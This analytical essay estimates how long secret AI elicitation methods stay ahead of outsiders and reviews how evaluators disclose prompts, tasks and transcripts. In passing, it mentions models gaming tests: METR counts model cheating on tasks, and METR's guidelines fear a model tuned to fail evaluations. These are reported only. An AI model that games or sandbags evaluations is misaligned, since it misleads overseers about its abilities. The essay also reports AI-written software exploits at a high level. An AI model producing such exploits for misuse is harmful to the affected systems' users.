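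The security firm Calif had already built an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw when Anthropic made its announcement. FreeBSD had published its warning about the flaw twelve days earlier, on 26 March. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how the firm asked Claude for an exploit on 29 March and had a working one about eight hours later, after roughly four hours of work by the model. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.6 could do this, but note that, unlike Mythos, it needed human guidance. Calif also started from the published warning, so it never had to search for the flaw.

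A separate project by the same firm did include the search. According to Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, Opus 4.6 produced 39 confirmed findings in FreeBSD in March, three of which became working exploits that Calif's experts verified. The firm published the prompts so that readers could judge how much humans had steered the work. So a publicly available model, directed by skilled people, could go from search to exploit before Anthropic announced Mythos.

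Outsiders haven't done the same work with little or no expert help. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues also tried several models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst failure each model caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos reached the top level, full control of the program, on ten targets.

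Anthropic measured its largest gap between models on 50 known flaws in Firefox, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Each attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, so it is weak evidence about attacks on real users. The gap is still strong evidence that the model matters for writing exploits, and Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos there. He points out that UK AISI found GPT-5.5 at a similar level to Mythos on its cyber evaluations, but those tests cover a wider range of hacking skills.

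Help Net Security noted in September that nobody had independently replicated the Firefox result. Few people could have tried, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

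## How long know-how stays ahead of open research

Anthropic could slow replication of the Firefox result by limiting who used Mythos Preview, but it couldn't stop other companies from building strong models. Similarly, withholding an elicitation method can delay others but not stop them, because people elsewhere keep working on the same problem, staff change jobs, and newer models often need less help than older ones.

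### A simple model of a secret's lifetime

Suppose an institute finds a way to get much more out of a model and keeps it secret. Its secrecy advantage is the time during which the method lets it do what outsiders can't. That time ends when another group finds the method independently, someone leaks or publishes it, or a newer model does as well without it.

Let N be the number of groups searching and r the yearly rate at which each one finds the method. A rate of 0.1 means that a group working alone would need ten years on average. Let l be the rate of leaks and publication, and o the rate at which such methods become unnecessary. If these rates are constant and independent, they add up to a total rate

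h = Nr + l + o

If an advantage ends at a constant rate h, the chance that it lasts at least t years is e^(−ht), and its mean duration is 1/h years. In an invented example, a popular method might be a better scaffold for software repair, and a specialist one might be a way of drawing out a model's skill at planning laboratory experiments.

| | Popular method | Specialist method |
|---|---|---|
| Groups searching (N) | 20 | 2 |
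| Rate for each group (r) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leaks and publication (l) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Becoming unnecessary (o) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total rate (h) | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Mean duration | 3.4 months | 10.9 months |
| Chance of lasting a year | 3% | 33% |

Rival groups end the popular method's advantage 57% of the time (2.0 out of 3.5). The specialist method has few rivals, so newer models end its advantage 73% of the time. Stopping every leak would therefore extend the institute's advantage only slightly, from 3.4 to 4 months for the popular method and from 10.9 to 12 months for the specialist one.

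The assumptions are too simple. An announcement can suddenly raise the rate of rediscovery, because people search harder once they know that something is possible. A constant rate leaves this out, and it also means that a year-old secret is no more likely to end next month than a new one. The groups aren't independent either, since they read the same papers and follow the same wrong leads. If the 20 groups were only as good as 5 independent ones, the popular method would stay secret for 6 months.

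The model also treats a method as either matched or not, though a copy may recover most but not all of the gain. It assumes that a group can use a method as soon as the group knows it, which is much more realistic for a prompt than for a test that takes thousands of hours to build.

### Cases with dates

Real cases give some idea of whether know-how's lead over open research should be measured in months. Each lead has to be counted from when the public first heard of the method, because outsiders rarely know when its holder first had it.

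#### Step-by-step prompting

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, the game's players and early OpenAI customers discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication when asked for the answer outright, but could often succeed if they wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Gwern's explanation is that errors compound. If each of n steps succeeds with probability P, the whole calculation succeeds with probability Pⁿ. Over five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%.

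*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a forum post from that period, openly shows how its author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers one step at a time. He was fairly confident that anyone patient could reproduce it in an hour. When a reader tried a similar question and got a muddled answer, the author replied that the reader might have given up too soon, and admitted that he had nearly quit several times himself. Like the laser builders, he had trouble putting everything he had learned into the instructions.

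Academic researchers came to the idea separately. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions "scratchpads", an earlier attempt to get models to write out intermediate calculations. In January 2022, 18 months after the players, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) tested the method systematically. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, eight worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. With these examples, PaLM beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a verifier.

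Wei and colleagues also showed that their method was easy to copy. It can be described in one sentence, and the wording of the worked examples hardly matters. Two other members of the team wrote their own examples, and these also beat ordinary prompts by a large margin. But the reasoning had to come before the answer, because when the model gave it afterward, the model did about as well as with no reasoning at all.

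One explanation for the 18-month delay is that researchers don't read gaming forums. Another is that few people had a suitable model, because Wei and colleagues found gains only in models with around 100 billion weights. If the second explanation is right, r was close to zero until large models spread and then rose quickly. The prompt has since lost most of its value on models trained to reason.

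#### Devin and SWE-agent

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that writes software. Cognition reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin scored 13.86% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. The previous best for an agent without help was 1.96%. Cognition published its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) three days later, but only selected customers could use Devin itself.

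Three weeks after the announcement, a team at Princeton released SWE-agent, which anyone could download. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels* reports that it solved 12.29% of SWE-bench with GPT-4. Its main addition was an interface that made files easier for a model to browse and edit, with a checker that caught syntax errors. The share of Devin's improvement that SWE-agent matched was

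(12.29 − 1.96) / (13.86 − 1.96) ≈ 87%

Even the remaining gap may be noise. Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark (about 570 problems), so its score has a margin of error of almost three points.

Three weeks is too short to design and test such a system, so the Princeton team, which had also created SWE-bench, had presumably started well before it heard of Devin. The case is a good example of the Nr part of the model because a rival group was already close when the period of secrecy began. The paper on the interface, *SWE-agent* (2024), came out in May, and from then on anyone could build on the design.

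#### OpenAI's Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) reports that it scored about 67% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 47.6% on the hardest questions. A team at Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build an open version. The team combined OpenAI's o1 model, which customers could already pay to use, with a text-only web browser and a tool for reading files. Its agent scored 55% on GAIA.

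The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reports that Microsoft's earlier system, Magentic-One, scored 46%. One day's work therefore closed about 44% of the gap between Magentic-One and OpenAI's product. The other 12 points were harder to close because OpenAI had used its newer o3 model and trained it for web tasks with reinforcement learning, while the Hugging Face team was renting its model and couldn't train it that way. The effect of that training is hard to separate from the effect of starting with a stronger model.

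McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes Tongyi DeepResearch, a free model that Alibaba released in September 2025 for the same kind of work as OpenAI's Deep Research. Its developers claim it is faster and cheaper than other agents capable of complex research. If it also matches the quality of OpenAI's system, the full method, including training, took seven and a half months to reproduce, compared with a day for the scaffold.

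#### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It published the model's scores but hid the raw reasoning and said little about the training. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a description of how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it reported 71.5% for R1 and 75.7% for o1. This is a more impressive match than SWE-agent's because DeepSeek had to train a model, not just write a scaffold.

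Models with equal scores may still differ in usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed only in the summer of 2026, with models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but rivals have more reason to match a published score than to match qualities that no benchmark tests.

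#### Medprompt

Medprompt shows that a method can lose its value even without a rival. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published it in November 2023. It combined worked examples similar to the question, reasoning that GPT-4 wrote, and a vote among several answers. With it, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a set of medical licensing questions, beating models that had extra medical training.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, ten months after the Medprompt paper. When Nori and colleagues tested it, o1-preview often did better with a plain prompt than GPT-4 did with Medprompt, and worked examples tended to hurt its performance. Someone who had kept Medprompt secret would have lost most of the advantage by then, even if no outsider had thought of it.

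#### 2026

More recent cases mostly concern whole models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before the announcement, so the two companies had reached a similar level independently, as Princeton and Cognition had.

Among methods, retained reasoning is the clearest case of a short lead. It greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, but one vendor already claims an equally high score using a public scaffold and a rival's model. Several companies also confirmed some of Mythos's findings within days, though they knew where to look.

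#### What the intervals add up to

| Know-how | First public | Caught up | Interval | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | July 2020 | January 2022 | 18 months | None |
| Medprompt | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months | None, no longer needed |
| Devin | March 2024 | April 2024 | 3 weeks | 1.6 points |
| o1's training | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months | None in mathematics, 4 points in science |
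| Deep Research, scaffold only | February 2025 | February 2025 | 1 day | 12 points |
| Deep Research, with training | February 2025 | September 2025 | 7.5 months | Uncertain |

Only the Devin, o1 and Deep Research cases involved know-how that a company withheld. Using the longer interval for Deep Research, their average is 4.2 months, which falls between the figures for the two invented methods. This agreement is weak evidence because, if durations follow the model, three cases with this average are compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 2 to 20 months.

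The sample also favours short intervals. A secret that nobody has matched or revealed can't appear in the table, and companies had their methods for some time before they announced them. OpenAI may have had the essentials of o1's training long before September 2024.

### How far open-weight models lag

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models rest on far more data, but they measure models, not methods. They matter for secrecy because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released or ensure that its safeguards stay in place. If a company restricts an ability in its own model, the restriction is meaningful only until an open model has the same ability.

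Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale where GPT-5 scores 150. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses AISI's own hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a newer estimate from a cyber version of the index.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
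| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate of a 4-month lag depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

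For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, was already five months old. By a strict comparison of scores, Kimi was at least five months behind, but Epoch's rule can treat a difference that small as a tie. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from 4 months to 6.

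The gap looks even larger in points. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Since the index rises about a point a month, we can use it to estimate o roughly. If a secret method is worth five points, the best closed models should make it unnecessary in about five months, and open models several months after that.

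All of these figures may understate the lag. Epoch points out that open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public with private tests, estimates that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It also notes that a poor hosting company can lower an open model's score on private tests, which would make the gap look too large.

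yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, separates the lag at a given level from the distance to the very best model. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. "Three months behind" was true of GLM-5.2 and still left it nine points short.

#### Cyber ability

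AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

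AISI didn't try to find the best prompts or scaffolds for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The lag it measured therefore includes an elicitation gap. A group with good methods and GLM-5.2 might already be able to do what AISI's figures suggest is a few months away.

The narrower gap may not last. GLM-5.2 matched models that predate the April 2026 jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jump. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. The article suggests that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may explain the pattern. If so, selling access to a model leaks some of what its developer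 knows, and l is never zero for a model on sale.

### Most published evaluations lag much further

The duration model measures the time until the first group succeeds. With 20 groups, each at a rate of 0.1 per year, that takes 6 months on average, but half of such groups would not have found the method after almost seven years on their own. Academic papers suggest that publication is slow to bring the other groups up to date.

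Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared each paper's best model with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch's index, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. If the index rises a point a month, that is a lag of roughly ten months, although the index didn't rise at a steady pace over the period they cover.

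Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. For the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who record the date also choose models more carefully, or because the estimated dates are too late. The estimates affect the size of the result but not its direction.

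Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap into three parts. Some researchers test an old model, and others test a cheaper version when a stronger one is available, as with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The rest of the gap comes from settings that nobody recorded. Among papers on reasoning models with full text available for analysis, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

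A paper can test a model well behind the best one and still reach the right conclusion, and Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests. They also used a language model to read the papers, since there were too many to code by hand. Their result still matters to anyone who relies on open research to judge what a withheld method might achieve. The best outside group may be a few months behind, but the paper a regulator happens to read probably uses much older methods.

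#### Allowing for methods that don't exist yet

Evaluators can also allow for outsiders' methods improving. An earlier, October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy required a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The policy used calendar time because the company had no better measure of how much those methods add.

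In the invented cases, the popular method has an 83% chance of losing its advantage within six months, and the specialist method has a 42% chance. Six months is a long time to leave a test of coding ability unchanged. That interval looks more reasonable for specialist know-how, if the rates are roughly right.

No good measurements exist. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for the group SaferAI, tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' figures into a trend over time. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data couldn't support a forecast. They wanted experiments on how well methods combine, and on tests of dangerous abilities in particular.

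### Secrets in other fields

Industry has a much longer history of keeping and losing secrets than AI evaluation does. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. A year corresponds to a total rate of 1, close to the specialist method's 1.1, although Mansfield's figure leaves out products that became obsolete before anyone copied them.

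Software flaws last far longer. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that the public hadn't known about. The exploits and the flaws they used survived an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years.

These figures allow a check on the assumption of a constant rate. With a mean of 6.9 years, the model predicts that a quarter of the flaws will be gone after

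6.9 × ln(4/3) ≈ 2.0 years

and that a quarter will last longer than 6.9 × ln 4 ≈ 9.6 years. Ablon and Bogart found 1.5 and 9.5. The model fits well at the long end and slightly underestimates how many secrets end early.

RAND also estimated that outsiders independently find about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws in a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 flaws and put the figure at 15% to 20%. In the model, Nr is about 0.06 for RAND's estimate and 0.16 to 0.22 for Herr and colleagues'. The sources may explain much of the difference. Herr and colleagues used public records, which contain flaws that many people were looking for, while RAND had access to a private collection whose owners valued flaws that others were unlikely to find.

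Even the higher estimate is a tenth of the popular method's 2.0. Rediscovering a flaw requires finding that exact flaw, whereas an elicitation method has many substitutes, as Wei and colleagues' independently written examples showed, so a rival can succeed without finding the original. Both flaw studies predate AI models that could search code at scale, so their rates may now be too low.

### What makes convergence quick or slow

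Rivals can aim for a public score and tell when they have matched it. Cognition and OpenAI both announced results on benchmarks that anyone could run, and in each case an open group reported a comparable score within weeks or days. AI Dungeon players had only anecdotes about step-by-step prompting. GSM8K, the benchmark where the technique produced its largest gain, didn't exist until 2021, and Wei and colleagues' paper followed soon after.

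Withholding a score leaves other researchers without a target, but it also defeats most of the purpose of having the score. A company can't use an unpublished result to attract customers, and an institute can't easily use one to warn anyone. Customers may also notice what a model can do without any announcement, as GPT-3's customers did.

Quick and inexpensive feedback raises r because a group can try more ideas. Someone writing a scaffold can get a result within hours, and an AI model can now try some of the ideas. Costs also fall when open models improve. AISI paid about $85 for a long run on its simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much the weakest on that test, so the saving only helps someone whose method works on weaker models too. Trial and error is more expensive in fine-tuning, which may be why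 Deep Research's scaffold took a day to imitate and a trained version took months.

Commercial demand increases both N and o. Many companies want better coding agents, so many groups search for the same scaffolds, and model developers have a strong incentive to train the benefit into their next release. The same pressure now applies to finding software flaws, where AISLE and others sell a service that competes with Mythos. But few customers pay for a better estimate of how far a model could help someone make a pathogen, and outsiders who try to improve the estimate may lack a safe way to check the answers. N is probably small for this kind of know-how, and o depends on whether general improvements happen to cover it.

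Scarce experts matter in a different way, because they add a delay that starts after rediscovery. Suppose that anyone who learns of the know-how needs a further time D before it is any use. Until then, only a newer model can end the advantage, and the mean duration becomes

(1 − e^(−oD)) / o + e^(−oD) / h

A half-year delay doubles the popular method's advantage from 3.4 to 6.8 months and raises the specialist method's from 10.9 to 12.3 months. The delay matters most for know-how that people would otherwise copy quickly.

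An institute with an expert-built task set keeps its advantage even if a rival learns on the first day exactly how it built the tasks, because the rival still has to recruit specialists to write and time new ones. Until those tasks are ready, little except saturation can end the advantage.

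## What evaluators publish and what they withhold

An institute can describe how it built a task set without giving much away, because a rival would still have to hire specialists to build a similar one. Publishing the tasks themselves would give away far more. Evaluators tend to be most open about general procedures and least open about test items. The details an outsider would need to copy a particular piece of elicitation fall in between, and evaluators vary a lot in how much of them they publish.

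### Current practice, part by part

| Part | Published | Held back | Main reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | METR's guidelines and example protocol, UK AISI's checklist | Developers' full procedures for tests of dangerous abilities | Misuse |
| Scaffolds | UK AISI's Inspect, commercial coding products | Some internal scaffolds, such as Anthropic's for finding software flaws | Commercial value, misuse |
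| Tasks | Descriptions and samples | Many complete tasks and their answers | Contamination |
| Transcripts | Logs from some public leaderboards, short extracts in reports | Most transcripts from private tests | Contamination, commercial secrecy |
| Fine-tuning | General descriptions | Data, training details and trained weights | Misuse, commercial value |

A published protocol can still be expensive to follow. METR designed its 2024 example protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars, so it helps a well-funded newcomer more than a university group.

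An evaluator who uses Inspect's built-in scaffold can disclose that part of the set-up by naming it. ARC Prize published the harness and cost with each of Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, so readers could see that the scores came from different set-ups.

Tasks are harder to generalise about. METR publicly describes some of its tasks, such as writing a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and keeps others private. Pass rates are the main statistic UK AISI reports from pre-release model tests, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A pass rate alone reveals little about the tasks or how staff prompted the model.

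Developers' reports on dangerous abilities are often just as sparse. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested knowledge of facts or planning, because the report gave no example question.

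### A report written under a contract

An outside evaluator may not be allowed to publish everything it wants to. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, opens with a note that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

METR regarded the review as a check for confidential information and intellectual property. It says that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now has. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on private information, so METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

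The report shows which parts of the work an outsider can repeat. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting cheating as success would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes, leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and doing both would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. A reader who disagrees with one of METR's rules can see roughly how much it matters, and anyone with access to the model can run a similar test.

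METR also estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. It extended the past trend and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally for 60 days. This gave a pessimistic time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper limit. An outsider could approximate the 13-hour figure from published time horizons but couldn't fully check the 20-hour limit, because METR's confidence in it depended partly on confidential information from OpenAI.

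Elicitation also depended on trust. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, but METR didn't independently verify this or OpenAI's other assurances. Readers learn that METR probably wasn't missing a major technique, but the report doesn't describe any such techniques.

METR also had little time. It first got access on 4 November, and on 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. It collected its main results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Better disclosure lets readers know when a test was rushed, but it can't make up for the lost time.

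### The case for withholding

The misuse argument for withholding know-how is strongest when the know-how is specific to a dangerous task. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give examples of details that could create a security risk, including how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon and how to complete critical parts of an attack. They also mention attention hazards, where a report does harm by drawing attention to a possibility, even without instructions.

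This argument covers much less than evaluators might like. A note that a model submits answers too early, or does better with a larger token budget, mostly helps ordinary customers, many of whom will discover this themselves within months.

Contamination can affect tests in any subject, including school mathematics. NIST's new testing programme therefore withholds its datasets from developers, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST uses common data, metrics and scoring so that developers can compare results.

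Replacing an exposed two-day task would cost $13,200, based on the earlier budget. An institute that published its whole set would have to replace every task to be sure that the next model hadn't seen any of them, and it might not find enough specialists in time.

A developer who had the tasks could also game an evaluation more easily. METR's guidelines raise the worry that a developer could adjust a model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder, because the evaluator tries to overcome the failures instead of only recording them.

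These reasons support keeping tasks private much better than they support hiding prompts, token limits or scaffolds. A developer may also have commercial reasons to hide a scaffold, but these are separate from protecting the public or the validity of a test.

### The case for sharing

Evaluators who can't learn from one another are more likely to under-elicit a model's capabilities. For example, keeping retained reasoning and compaction secret would have protected nobody, and an evaluator who didn't know about those two settings would have badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

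UK AISI has helped evaluators follow common practices by publishing its elicitation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which Britain belongs, refers evaluators to that protocol. The network also wants them to keep full logs and record the exact model version, provider, code and settings, so that others can judge whether a test was fair.

Sharing also helps people find mistakes. By reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while the others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred set-up. After someone discovered a loophole involving the software's version history, people could use public logs to check how much it had affected old leaderboard entries.

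Even one disclosed setting can explain a puzzling result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. Readers could compare the two sets of results because OpenAI had disclosed the format.

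The third argument is about wasted work. If ten groups each spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning a scaffold for the same new model, they would spend 20 to 30 engineer-weeks in total, much of it on the same failures. Sharing wouldn't save all of that time, because methods transfer poorly to the next model and different teams sometimes find different improvements. A group that starts from someone else's recipe may also stop looking once it matches the published score. Publishing the failures as well as the final recipe would help other groups without encouraging them to stop at that score.

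More people now depend on evaluation results that they can't check themselves. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that these results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance, and insurance underwriting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls for enough detail to let readers interpret results accurately, but accepts that disclosure norms will vary between evaluators.

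### What rules and standards require

#### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it. A test lacks it if, for example, a broken scaffold causes a low score. External validity means that results hold under real conditions as well as test conditions.

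All three are relevant to elicitation, but none requires publication. A developer could, in principle, demonstrate reproducibility to a regulator without showing its prompts to anyone else.

#### STREAM

STREAM is a voluntary reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria, three of them on elicitation. To meet the most relevant one, developers must specify "the actions taken to surface the full range of model capabilities".

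For partial credit, a report must list the methods used in each evaluation, including prompting, ways of choosing among answers, tools, scaffolds and any fine-tuning. Full credit requires much more detail:

- the process for designing prompts, with examples if possible
- the data used for fine-tuning
- limits on tokens or time
- settings such as temperature

Developers may leave out sensitive details. If those details are needed to show that the elicitation was rigorous, McCaslin and colleagues want a third party to see them and vouch for the work in the report. Developers may also keep methods for bypassing safeguards private if they share them with at least one outside body, such as a government institute. They can redact major parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still judge how complex the task is.

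STREAM measures the quality of the reporting rather than of the test. A developer that fully describes a weak attempt at elicitation can still get full marks for that criterion, though readers would at least know that the attempt was weak.

Reed and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the STREAM standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. They chose the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because these were among the most detailed available. None of the reports included an example question or gave full details of elicitation for any of its chemical and biological benchmarks.

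The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Judging whether a report meets a criterion takes some interpretation, so two people assessed most tests separately, and the companies had a chance to object.

#### NIST's draft guidance

NIST published AI 800-2, its voluntary draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimization". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists it among the draft's principles for designing a test, along with comparability, external validity and cost control.

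Giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simple, but the prompt may suit one model better than another. The International Network's answer is to score all models the same way and let the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who do this have more reason to publish their prompts, because readers cannot assume that every model got the same one.

The Princeton researchers quote NIST's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". They say NIST describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, but they want it to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. When they read full records of customer-service agents, the most common violation they found was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a success rate would not have revealed.

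CAISI's own advice allows more secrecy. Evaluators who can't release every transcript can release a representative subset. If commercial secrecy or a private benchmark prevents even that, they can publish their settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

#### Developers' safety frameworks

Developers also make promises about future tests in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

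Risk analysis and evaluation is the part of the assessment closest to elicitation, and the median score there was 17%. Combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion gives 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas, compared with 75% for risk governance. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but none has yet published a strong example of risk analysis. Risk analysis and evaluation also covers how much risk a company will accept, so the 17% doesn't directly measure how well companies justify their elicitation effort.

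Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may test more than it has promised. Vague promises still matter because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear under the law what counts as a violation. A company that promised a specific amount of elicitation would be easier to hold to account than one that promised to test "as appropriate".

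### Options between secrecy and publication

#### Private sharing

Evaluators can share methods with each other without publishing them. A government institute, for example, could test a developer's prompts on the same model and report whether the prompts had obvious room for improvement. This would catch some under-elicitation without revealing the methods to criminals.

The public would have to trust both the developer and the reviewer, who may depend on the developer for access. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a contract can limit what a reviewer may say. Groups outside the arrangement also don't learn the methods, so they keep duplicating the work. Every new recipient adds some risk of a leak.

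#### Releasing a sample of tasks

Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example keeps many of the benefits of a private test while telling readers a lot about it. A larger sample lets outsiders run some of the test themselves. If an institute released 10 of its 60 tasks, chosen at random, replacing them at $13,200 each would cost $132,000.

Ten tasks are too few to confirm a headline score. If a model succeeds half the time, the standard error of its score on ten tasks is

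√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16

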